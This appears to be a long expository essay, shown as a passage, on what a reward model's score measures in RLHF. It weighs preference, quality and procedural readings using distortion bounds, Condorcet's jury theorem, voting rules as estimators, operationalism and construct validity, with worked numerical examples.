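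Gölz and colleagues use this to show that every method must lose some utility if each user contributes only one comparison. To illustrate their construction with numbers, suppose 19 per cent of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 81 per cent value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The special response has an average utility of 0.19, against 0.08 for the rest. But every response wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so the data don't show which one is special. With a large set of responses, any method will almost certainly miss it and end up with less than half the achievable average utility.

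The exact lower bound is (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)), which is close to β/2 when β is large and equals about 2.34 when β is 4.6. It grows with β because users who almost always make the same choice reveal almost nothing about how strong their preferences are. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) confirms that choosing more carefully which pairs to show doesn't lower the bound.

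One method reaches the bound exactly. Nash learning from human feedback skips the single score and works with the choice rates for pairs. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat on average, as in a game where an opponent may pick any alternative. (This also lets it handle preferences that run in a circle.) RLHF does worse:

| Method | Distortion if the language model may change freely | Distortion if it must stay near its starting point |
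|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β, at most of the order of β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

With β at 4.6, the upper limit for RLHF in the middle column is about 5.5. The exponential growth in the last column comes from a case where nearly all comparisons involve a popular response that the language model can hardly produce. The scores of the other two responses then depend on how they fare against the popular one, and a tiny group of people who strongly favor the worse of the two can give it the higher score. RLHF must choose between these two, and it chooses the worse one. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can have no upper limit.

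These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how well RLHF does when the compared responses come from the same model that developers then train. Measured losses can be much smaller. Brodkey and colleagues took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person and used held-out ratings to measure satisfaction. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst. A method that could offer different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08.

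Asking each annotator for more than one comparison can help tell the groups apart. In the construction above, someone who picks the special response in two separate comparisons probably belongs to the 19 per cent, but a method can use this only if it can link the two answers. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the different types of annotator under mild structural conditions. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a related finding by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. The two findings rest on different assumptions, but both rely on having several judgments from the same person. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training ignores which judgments came from the same person, even when the dataset records it.

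### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which a single model outputs a range of utilities for each response. One version gives each response a mean and a standard deviation, and choices follow Thurstone's general formula, with the standard deviations as the fluctuations and no correlation between them. A response that divides annotators should get a large standard deviation. The other version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced utility values. In both, the spread is meant to capture hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it needn't shrink as the dataset grows.

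They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest response in one part of the dataset and the less harmful response in the other. The criterion is hidden context for a reward model trained on both parts. But in the original data, the model could infer the criterion from the prompt, since most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behavior. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original annotators 63 per cent of the time when it used the same criterion as they had.

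To test whether the method detected the mixture, they computed the share of the variation in utility that the response text accounts for. In the version with means and standard deviations, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined. In the other version, the share also fell, from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41.

The second test used 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The distributional rows below are for the version with ten values. The cautious form of that version ranks a response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution instead of the average.

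| Reward model | Training labels | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both sets of labels favored the harmful response in a quarter of the pairs, far more often than the harmlessness model and about half as often as the helpfulness model. The distributional model did no better when it ranked responses by their average scores. It improved when it ranked them cautiously, by their worst plausible scores. That suits jailbreaks, where a response that fails on one criterion should rank low however well it does on the other, but it would be a strange way to settle a disagreement about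 how long answers should be.

The experiment shows that a model can detect a conflict in its labels without information about where the conflict is. It is weaker evidence about disagreement between people, because the researchers created a sharp conflict between two criteria, and many of the labels came from a language model. The method also treats the utilities of the two responses in a pair as independent, although the same annotator judges both. The proof about average utility still applies to the method, since it learns from the same comparisons.

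### A ranking that nobody holds

In the example with A, B and C, the fitted scores rank the responses B, A, C, but none of the 100 annotators ranks them that way. Such scores would represent the utilities of what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical" user.

This order also depends on how developers process the annotators' choices. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the model, treating the minority's votes as noise. The fitted scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of pairs they win. A comes first because it wins both of its pairs. Nash learning would also produce A every time, because a majority prefers A to each alternative. The same 100 people can thus appear to favor A or B, depending on whether developers first take a majority vote, a step they may regard as mere data cleaning.

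The preference reading is still correct in a narrower form. As long as the theorem's assumptions roughly hold, a higher score means that a randomly chosen annotator is more likely to pick this response over a randomly chosen alternative. This is a fact about people's choices that can be established without an external standard. But that likelihood is an average over the annotators and over whichever responses the developers put in the pool. It doesn't show which of two given responses most annotators would choose, or how much the choice matters to them.

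Where annotators mostly agree, this qualification hardly matters. Where they are divided, the Borda count ranks responses that few people object to above responses that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues mention the standard complaint that this rewards blandness. An assistant that knew who was asking could avoid the compromise by giving different people different answers. If all 100 annotators must get the same answer, B is reasonable because each of them ranks it first or second, but 60 of them would still prefer A.

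## The view that the score estimates how good a response is

Suppose an annotator picks "Jacob Zuma" over the longer answer and later looks up who is president of South Africa. They would probably say they had made a mistake, and a conscientious annotator would want to change the label. This reaction makes sense if the annotator was trying to pick the better answer, but it is hard to see what there is to correct if the label only recorded what they liked at the time. A defender of the preference reading could reply that the annotator had wanted the correct answer and misidentified it. But the defender would then be conceding the starting point of the quality reading, which is that a label can be wrong about something other than the choice itself.

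Developers also use the score as a measure of how good a response is. Sun and colleagues say the main purpose of reward modeling is to improve a language model's outputs by "identifying the good response", and Liu and colleagues treat the fitted score as the objective for improving the model. The choices of OpenAI's contractors were useful as evidence about which responses would serve the people who later used InstructGPT, and OpenAI presumably had little interest in the contractors' own tastes.

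The argument from use isn't decisive, because the contractors' preferences might have stood in for the users' preferences. It also shows only what developers want from the score. Showing that the score does estimate quality requires a reason to think that the annotators' errors mostly cancel out.

### A true value and a personal bias

Sun and colleagues' model of annotation supplies a reason of this kind. In the model, each response y has a fixed "oracle" utility r(y), to which annotator A adds a personal bias b(y, A). They assume that, for any two responses, the difference between the biases follows the standard logistic distribution across annotators and is drawn independently for each comparison. The annotator picks y₁ over y₂ when b(y₂, A) − b(y₁, A) is smaller than r(y₁) − r(y₂), which under this assumption happens with the Bradley–Terry probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)).

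The assumption about the biases also makes the errors cancel. The standard logistic distribution is symmetric around zero, so a bias toward y₁ is as common as an equally large bias toward y₂. Annotators may overrate both responses, as long as they don't tend to overrate one more than the other. If y₁ is better, more than half of the annotators will pick it, and the fitted difference in scores will approach the true difference in utility. The exact shape of the distribution matters less, since a normal distribution centered on zero would also put the better response ahead.

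Now suppose that annotators as a group favour confident prose, and that this raises y₂'s apparent quality by 1 relative to y₁. The probability of choosing y₁ becomes σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − 1). If y₁ is truly better by 0.5, only 38 per cent of annotators will pick it, and the reward model will learn that y₂ is better by 0.5. Hiring more annotators would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

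The comparisons can't show whether the biases center on zero, because the choices would be the same if the group's liking for confident prose were part of the utilities. Calling these "oracle" utilities therefore requires other evidence about the annotators' errors.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

People hoped that many fallible judgments would combine into a correct one long before reward modeling existed. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a result of this kind for votes in 1785. At a cattle fair in 1906, Francis Galton examined people's guesses about the slaughter weight of an ox and found that the middle guess was within 0.8 per cent of the true weight, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021).

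His *jury theorem* concerns a group that decides by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose each voter has the same probability p > 1/2 of being right, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

With three voters and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. The same calculation for other groups gives:

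| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter's accuracy is 0.6 | Majority right if each voter's accuracy is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| 101 | about 0.98 | about 0.02 |

A short proof by Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, explains why the columns move in opposite directions. Take a group of n = 2m + 1 voters and add two more. The newcomers can change the result only if the existing majority is a single vote. They rescue a wrong decision if the correct side was one vote behind and both newcomers are right, and they spoil a right one if the correct side was one vote ahead and both are wrong. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the change in the group's accuracy:

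C(n, m) · [p(1 − p)]^(m+1) · (2p − 1)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of n. Everything except the last factor is positive, so each addition helps when p is above one half and hurts when p is below it.

Sun and colleagues' assumptions imply both of Condorcet's conditions. Because the biases center on zero, an annotator is more likely than not to pick the better response in any pair. This probability grows with the gap in utility between the two responses (a gap of 0.41 corresponds to an accuracy of 60 per cent). Because the biases are independent, one annotator's error doesn't make another's more likely.

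### Voting rules as estimators

With more than two responses, it is less obvious how to combine the votes. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) contrast two views of what voting is for. On one view, voters have idiosyncratic preferences and the aim is a good compromise. On the other, some candidates are better than others regardless of what the voters think, and the votes are "noisy estimates of this absolute quality". Someone who takes the second view can choose a voting rule as a statistical estimator, by modeling how voters make mistakes and picking the outcome that makes the actual votes most probable.

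Condorcet assumed that a voter orders any two candidates correctly with a fixed probability above one half. He worked out the most probable ranking for two and three candidates, and the economist Peyton Young solved the general case two centuries later. The most probable ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise judgments. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) also shows, contrary to Condorcet's claim, that a candidate who beats every other by a majority isn't always the most likely to be the best, and that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate.

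This matters for reward models because their scores tend to follow the Borda count. In the earlier example, 60 annotators ranked three responses A, B, C and 40 ranked them B, C, A. The fitted scores put B first, although a majority preferred A to B. This looks like a distortion if the score measures preference, but if it estimates quality, B may well be the better response and the majority mistaken.

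Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the Borda count is the right estimator if voters err in such a way that the probability of a vote doubles with each additional candidate it places below the truly best one. If A is best, the 60 votes place two candidates below it and the 40 votes place none, for a total of 60 × 2 = 120. If B is best, the total is 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140. The votes are therefore 2²⁰, or about a million, times as probable if B is best as if A is.

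Under Condorcet's pattern of errors, the votes favour A instead. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 80 of the annotators' pairwise judgments, and B, A, C contradicts 100. If annotators order each pair correctly 60 per cent of the time, the votes are about 3,300 times as probable under the first ranking as under the second. B becomes the likelier best response, as Young's correction allows, only if their accuracy is below about 50.5 per cent. The same votes can be overwhelming evidence for A or for B, depending on the kind of errors annotators make.

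In this example both patterns are implausible anyway. If 100 people were making independent errors around one true ranking, some would almost certainly have produced one of the other four possible rankings. Two blocs whose members all gave the same ranking look much more like two groups with different standards.

Independence also matters because without it, as Conitzer and Sandholm show, any voting rule is the best estimator for some pattern of errors. For any rule, we can assume a pattern in which voters never jointly produce a set of votes on which the rule would go wrong. That a method estimates quality under some assumptions is therefore little reason to favor it unless those assumptions resemble what annotators do.

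### A fact to be right about

Jury theorems require a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the group votes, and whether one exists can depend on what the group is asked. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* uses the British referendum on EU membership as an example. Asking voters whether they "prefer" to remain seems to invite them to report a preference. Whether membership is "better" and whether it is "better for the UK" seem to be two different questions, each of which voters could answer incorrectly.

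Comparisons of responses vary in the same way. There is a fact about who the president is and about whether a summary is too long, but there may be none about which of two birthday poems is better. Asking which response is better overall can also be ambiguous. If one annotator judges accuracy and another judges tone, they can disagree without either being wrong, and their majority then does not estimate any one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar ambiguity in presidential elections, where voters might be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. It treats this ambiguity as a bigger practical problem than the absence of facts. The ambiguity is also easier to fix, since a developer can write a more specific question.

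### Accuracy above one half

Agreement between annotators doesn't show how accurate they are. In the project on Reddit summaries, researchers agreed on 73 per cent of comparisons. If each had the same accuracy a on every pair and they erred independently, then a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73, so their accuracy was either 84 or 16 per cent. If they shared some of their errors, the same agreement would be compatible with any average accuracy from about 14 to 86 per cent.

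Tasks where the order of quality is known provide better evidence. When attorneys compared legal work of deliberately varied quality, their individual choices were often wrong, but their pooled choices nearly recovered the intended order, as we would expect from the jury theorem. This supports the quality reading without relying on anyone's intentions, at least for experts judging work in their own field.

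However, annotators who are usually right may still be usually wrong about certain kinds of pairs. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who happens to look exactly like the murderer on a security video. Jurors who do well across all trials will mostly get this one wrong, and a larger jury would be even more likely to convict. A fluent answer with a subtle error may have the same effect on annotators, so the accuracy of 0.4 in the table isn't just a curiosity. (How often annotators share errors of this sort is an empirical matter with a literature of its own.)

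### Independent errors

Anything that misleads one annotator is likely to mislead others, even if they never speak to one another, because they read the same two texts, follow the same instructions, and often have similar backgrounds.

The way developers collect labels makes the comparisons even less independent. Each InstructGPT contractor labeled responses to many prompts, so one person's taste for short answers could affect hundreds of labels. Sun and colleagues' model, by contrast, draws a new bias for every comparison. The 36 comparisons from one contractor's ranking of nine responses also can't count as 36 independent votes.

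### A jury of one

Only one annotator judges most pairs. A typical dataset has N/2 comparisons for N responses, but according to Sun and colleagues, estimating each response's score separately takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. By contrast, Chatbot Arena compares whole language models, and each model had taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average.

Votes can only be pooled inside the reward model, as it generalizes from one pair to another. Liu and colleagues describe a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of features of the response. Training is then a logistic regression on the differences in features between the chosen and the rejected response. Suppose that 10,000 pairs each contain one response with an arithmetic error, and that each pair gets a single vote. If annotators choose the response without the error 60 per cent of the time, 4,000 votes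 are wrong. But if the reward model has a feature that corresponds to arithmetic errors, all 10,000 votes help determine that feature's weight, and the model will almost certainly learn that such errors are bad. It can then rank the responses in each pair more accurately than the annotators did.

This is perhaps the best argument for the quality reading, since it explains how a score could be more reliable than the labels behind it. But the same mechanism reinforces shared biases. If annotators tend to pick the longer response whether or not it is better, the reward model will learn from thousands of votes to score longer responses higher. Mistakes about rare facts, such as who holds a particular office, may also go uncorrected, because few other pairs involve those facts.

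Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a neural network's predictions approach the true choice probabilities as the number of comparisons grows. This supports the idea that single labels can be enough. But these are probabilities of annotators' choices, so estimating true quality from them still requires the annotators' biases to center on zero.

### Unequal and dependent annotators

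Defenders of the quality reading can draw on later theorems that relax Condorcet's conditions. Owen, Grofman and Feld showed that voters don't all need the same accuracy. For a very large group of independent voters, Condorcet's conclusion holds if their average accuracy exceeds one half. *OpinionRank* (2021), which deals with extracting correct labels from unreliable annotators, and Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, both cite this result.

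In small groups, though, weaker members can make the majority less accurate. If one annotator is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent, the majority of the three is right only about 79 per cent of the time, so the developer would do better to ask the expert alone. The optimal rule weights each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the annotator's probability of being right. This gives the expert a weight of 2.20 and each of the others 0.41. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training gives all their labels equal weight.

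To use such weights, a developer has to know which annotators are accurate. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (Allouche, Lang and Yger, 2021) traces one approach to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 proposed a statistical algorithm that estimates true labels without any known answers. Such methods generally rely on several people labeling the same items. Allouche and colleagues look for signs of reliability within a single answer, letting annotators select every option they consider possible and giving more weight to those who select fewer. On three sets of image annotations, this recovered the correct answers better than counting selections.

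Karge considers voters who learn how reliable they are and abstain when they aren't confident enough, and proves that as the group grows, its chance of choosing correctly still approaches 100%. A labeling project could copy this by letting annotators skip pairs. But Karge's voters learn their reliability from feedback on whether they were right, so someone must already know the correct answers to some questions.

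Dependence between voters is harder to handle. In one model, voters with accuracy p each copy an opinion leader with probability f and otherwise judge independently. When the leader is wrong, about (1 − f)p of the others vote correctly, and a large group overrules the leader only if this share exceeds one half. With p = 0.6, f must be below one sixth. A modest amount of copying therefore prevents the group from becoming almost certain to be right. A bad example in a labeling guide could have the same effect, even if the annotators never meet.

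Dietrich and Spiekermann propose a more general solution. They hold fixed everything that influences all the voters in a given case, which makes it plausible that the remaining errors are independent. In some cases the shared evidence is misleading, so the voters will be unreliable. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume only that each accuracy above 0.5 is at least as common as the accuracy equally far below it, so that 0.7, for example, is at least as common as 0.3. Larger groups still do better under this assumption, but they don't become infallible.

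Suppose annotators have an accuracy of 0.7 on 80 per cent of pairs and 0.3 on the other 20 per cent. A single annotator is right 62 per cent of the time. As more annotators label each pair, the majority's accuracy rises towards 80 per cent but no further, because the majority is almost always wrong about the misleading pairs. The quality reading is probably more defensible in a more modest form, in which the choices contain real information about quality and pooling can bring out more of it, but some errors remain however much data the developer collects.

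### What could make a moral answer better

Suppose a user's family business has failed, and the user asks what to tell their dying father, who wants to know whether it survived. One response recommends a comforting lie and the other recommends the truth. If the score estimates how good a response is, there must be something that could make one of these responses better regardless of which one the annotators choose.

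A moral realist, who believes that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, can say that one piece of advice is right. On this view, the score estimates moral facts much as it estimates other facts. The realist still has to explain why annotators should be right about moral facts more often than not, and experimenters cannot check their accuracy as they can with arithmetic.

But the reading doesn't require realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a constructivist, who thinks people create moral facts through their shared practices, can also use jury theorems, as long as those facts were created before the vote. Someone who rejects moral facts altogether can use a written policy as the standard. If the policy forbids an assistant from recommending that someone deceive a relative, the truthful response is better by that standard, and an annotator who picks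 the other has misapplied the policy. The standard could also be which advice would serve the user's interests.

Whatever the standard is, it must not depend on the votes. A developer who defines the better response as the one that most annotators choose has made it impossible for the majority to be wrong, and has in effect adopted the preference reading. The same thing happens if the developer rewrites the policy after each disagreement to match the majority. (If annotators are there as authorities whose decision counts because they made it, then no standard of this kind applies.)

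A further difficulty is that users' interests differ. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss theorems in which each voter tries to identify what is best for themselves and may be mistaken. Under suitable conditions, a majority vote in a large group will find the option that is best for most people. But as in the Pell Grant example, the response that is best for most users can be much worse for the rest, and so worse on average. Annotators could instead try to judge what would be best for everyone, but they may know little about other users' lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open question which approach is better at finding what is best for the group.

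Relying on a policy also means that the score estimates only how well a response complies with that policy. An annotator who thinks that lying to the dying father would be kinder can still apply the policy accurately and choose the truthful response. A critic could therefore accept the score as an estimate of compliance and still believe that the policy is wrong about this case.

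## The view that the score is only what the procedure yields

The preference and quality readings both assume that the score measures something that existed before anyone compared the responses, either the annotators' preferences or the response's merit. The procedural reading drops this assumption, and some of the results so far make that tempting. The same 100 people can appear to favor response A or response B depending on whether developers take a majority vote first, and people who repeated their comparisons three days later changed about a third of their choices. Perhaps the score is just the number produced when particular people compare particular responses under particular instructions and a computer fits a curve to the results.

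### Bridgman and the meaning of length

The general form of this idea comes from physics. Percy Bridgman worked at pressures so high that existing gauges broke down, so he had to invent new ways to measure them. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he wrote that by any concept we mean "nothing more than a set of operations", a view that became known as *operationalism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts his main example, length. People measure a room with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light. Bridgman held that these are strictly two concepts, but that there is a practical reason to use one name if both methods give the same number wherever physicists can use both.

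In reward modeling, the operation includes the instructions, the annotators, the pool of responses, any majority vote, the network and the loss. Strictly speaking, if a developer changes any of these, the score measures something else.

The best argument for this strictness is that it guards against careless extrapolation. Bridgman thought physicists before Einstein were wrong to assume that "at the same time" meant something for distant events just because it did for events in one place. He warned that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff", and reward models don't have one either. A reward model returns a score for a legal brief even if its annotators only compared recipes. During reinforcement learning, the language model may drift toward text unlike anything the annotators saw, and the reward model will still score that text, even though no comparisons support those scores.

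The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that this view makes concepts multiply. A developer who adds 10,000 comparisons from new contractors usually hopes to get a better estimate of the same thing, but a strict operationalist has to say that the developer is now measuring something new. Agreement between the old and new scores doesn't fully answer the objection. *Operationism again* gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37, a match that means nothing without a concept that relates the two measurements.

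### Causes behind the choices

In psychology, a latent variable is an unobserved quantity, such as intelligence, that a statistical model uses to account for people's answers. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that such models make sense only if the latent variable really exists. In what they call a *reflective* model, the attribute causes the observations, as when dominant people say they would make good military leaders because they are dominant. In a *formative* model, the observations determine the attribute. For example, researchers combine income, education and neighborhood into socioeconomic status, so a pay raise increases a person's status.

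The Bradley–Terry score can be read as a cause of annotators' choices or as a summary of them. In the model's equation it looks like a cause, since the scores determine the probabilities of the choices. But the fitted scores also summarize each response's average share of wins, much as socioeconomic status summarizes a person's circumstances. If the score is only a summary, saying that annotators chose a response because its score was high explains nothing. Borsboom (2006) makes a similar point about principal components, which are statistical summaries of test results and so can't have caused those results.

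The realist can reply that the summary would be arbitrary if it reflected nothing real. Suppose a test has questions a, b and c. A strict operationalist must hold that a and b together measure one thing and that b and c measure another, so the whole test measures no single thing. Similarly, a reward model uses the comparisons of A with B and of A with C to set one score for A, which is reasonable if both comparisons depend on something about A. The realist can also argue that treating the score as a mere tool does not explain why a reward model can predict choices between responses that were not in its training data.

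An operationalist could answer the first argument by counting the whole dataset and the fitting as a single operation. The second argument is harder to avoid. Something in the responses or the annotators must affect the choices in a regular way, though it needn't be one thing. Accuracy, length and warmth could each contribute.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A developer could apply this by showing annotators two answers that differ only in the name of the president, and then two that differ only in length. The developer could also show the same pair to people with different tastes, in which case differences in the results would come from the annotators. Realism about the attribute is therefore compatible with reading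 the score as a measure of preference or of quality.

The causal claim can also be modest. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, restates the 2003 paper's claim that differences in a latent variable between people may cause differences in their test scores, even if the variable plays no causal role within any one person. By analogy, differences in accuracy between responses could explain why annotators choose some more often than others, even if no annotator consults anything like an inner score.

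### What a good fit shows

The model predicted a win rate of 84 per cent for y₁ over y₃ from win rates of 70 per cent for y₁ over y₂ and for y₂ over y₃. If annotators then chose y₁ over y₃ at that rate, and similar checks succeeded for many other responses, that would be good evidence that the responses lie along one dimension and that the differences between them add up consistently.

A good fit wouldn't show what the dimension is. If annotators judged only by length, and the log odds of their choices were proportional to the difference in word count, the model would fit perfectly. It would fit just as well if they judged by accuracy in the same way. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a real case. Researchers have used latent variables to extract the capabilities behind language models' benchmark results, but the dominant variable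 appears to be a stand-in for model size.

A good fit doesn't show that the dimension exists. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration that coin tosses, treated as answers to test questions, agree perfectly with the Rasch model. The Rasch model is a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model and gives the probability of a correct answer as σ(ability − difficulty). Similarly, if annotators clicked at random, every choice rate would approach 50 per cent, and the Bradley–Terry model would fit perfectly with equal scores for all responses.

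### Three annotators and a cycle

The assumption of one dimension can also fail when every annotator is perfectly consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as follows:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
| 2 | y₂ | y₃ | y₁ |
| 3 | y₃ | y₁ | y₂ |

Two of the three prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. Scores that matched these majorities would need r₁ > r₂ > r₃ and also r₃ > r₁, which is impossible. Replacing the sigmoid with another increasing curve wouldn't help. Each response wins half of its comparisons on average, so Bradley–Terry training gives all three the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair, although the actual split is 67 to 33. Annotators who clicked at random would produce the same three scores.

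Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, some set of scores agrees with the majority on every pair exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. Checking for cycles of three is enough, because any longer cycle implies one. Suppose a longer cycle starts y₁, y₂, y₃. If a majority prefers y₃ to y₁, these three responses form a cycle. Otherwise a majority prefers y₁ to y₃, and leaving out y₂ gives a shorter cycle. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

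They also estimate by simulation that about 6 per cent of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle. If at least three annotators each pick a ranking at random, the probability of having no cycle falls exponentially as the number of responses grows, so a cycle becomes almost certain.

A rough calculation shows why. Three annotators who rank three responses at random produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6 per cent. If 300 responses are divided into 100 separate trios, the chance that none forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, about 0.3 per cent, and this ignores millions of other possible trios.

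Random rankings describe annotators who agree about nothing. Liu and colleagues extend the result to cases where some responses are more popular than others, but they keep the popularity weights within fixed bounds, so a long list will still contain many responses of similar popularity. The result therefore shows that no score is likely to match every majority on a long list, but not that cycles affect many of the pairs that matter, such as a correct answer and an incorrect one. Cycles among similar responses, such as 20 birthday greetings, would do little harm.

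Where a cycle does occur, it is a strong argument for the procedural reading and against the preference reading. Each annotator has a clear preference, but the group has no consistent order for the scores to describe, and training produces scores anyway. A defender of the quality reading could still say that there is a true order and that some annotators are wrong about it.

### When only the order matters

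Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only what they call *order consistency*. For any two responses, the learned score r̂ should put them in the same order as the true utility r:

(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)) · (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) > 0

Any increasing transformation of the true utility satisfies this condition. If a developer generates three responses and keeps the one with the highest score, scores of 0, 1 and 2 lead to the same choice as 0, 1 and 4. Sun and colleagues suggest that a reward model can rank responses correctly without predicting choice rates, just as a classifier can pick the right category without giving accurate probabilities. As an alternative to Bradley–Terry training, they train an ordinary classifier to predict from each response separately whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's output as the score.

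Reinforcement learning generally uses more than the order. The standard objective is

average score − τ · (distance from the starting model)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, the best solution gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/τ). Suppose three responses start out equally likely and τ is 1. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the trained model produces the top response 67 per cent of the time. With scores of 0, 1 and 4, it does so 94 per cent of the time.

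If τ is close to zero, the trained model almost always produces the highest-scoring response in both cases, so the order of the responses is nearly enough to determine its behavior. Liu and colleagues note that developers typically choose a small τ. But this assumes that the language model can learn to give the best response to every prompt. Suppose training can only produce one of two imperfect models. One always writes responses that score 1, while the other writes responses that score 0 half the time and 3 half the time. Their average scores are 1 and 1.5, so training produces the second. Taking the square root of every score preserves the order of the responses, but the averages become 1 and 0.87, so training produces the first model instead.

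The gaps between scores therefore matter, and they depend partly on the developer's choice of curve. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a choice rate of 99 per cent implies a gap 5.4 times as large as a rate of 70 per cent does. Under Thurstone's model, which assumes normal noise, the ratio is 4.4. The annotators' choices are the same in both cases, so this part of what the language model learns comes from the fitting procedure.

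### Construct validity

If the measuring procedure defines the concept, there is no point in asking whether the procedure measures it correctly. Psychologists who used operational definitions still wanted to ask that, and they developed the idea of *construct validity*, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure. Evidence for construct validity comes from how the measurement relates to other things.

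*Convergent evidence* is agreement between different measures of the same concept. If a reward score measures the quality of medical answers, it should tend to agree with doctors' grades and with fact checks. *Discriminant evidence* is the absence of a strong relation where the concept gives no reason to expect one. For example, adding empty sentences to an answer shouldn't raise its score. Both kinds are necessary, because doctors' grades and reward scores might agree just because both favor long answers. Yang and colleagues note that language models used as judges are sensitive to irrelevant features such as wordiness and the order of the responses.

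A third kind of evidence is *measurement invariance*, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, define for a test result X and a latent attribute ξ:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of results and g is a group. For instance, two equally extraverted people should be equally likely to give each answer on a personality test, whatever their groups. If they aren't, Sühr and colleagues say, either the test is flawed or the attribute differs between the groups.

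For a reward model, the groups could be different annotators or different tasks. Suppose experts choose y₁ over y₂ 90 per cent of the time and novices 75 per cent. The fitted score gap is 2.20 for the experts and 1.10 for the novices. If the novices' gaps are half as large on every other pair too, both groups probably respond to the same attribute and the novices are noisier. If some gaps are reversed, one score can't have the same meaning for both groups. That would cast doubt on the measurement if the score is supposed to measure quality, but if it is supposed to measure preference, the reversal may simply show that the groups want different things. Across tasks, the question is whether a gap of 1 between two summaries means the same as a gap of 1 between two computer programs.

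### One quality or several

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, take a realist position on quality. They have language models rate texts and images using four versions of a judging prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. The probability that an item j gets a rating of at least k under version p is

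P(rating ≥ k) = σ(α_p(θ_j − β_pk))

Here θ_j is the item's latent quality, β_pk is the threshold for the rating, and α_p is how sharply ratings respond to quality. Only the sharpness and thresholds can change with the prompt, because Choi and colleagues regard quality as "an intrinsic property" of the item.

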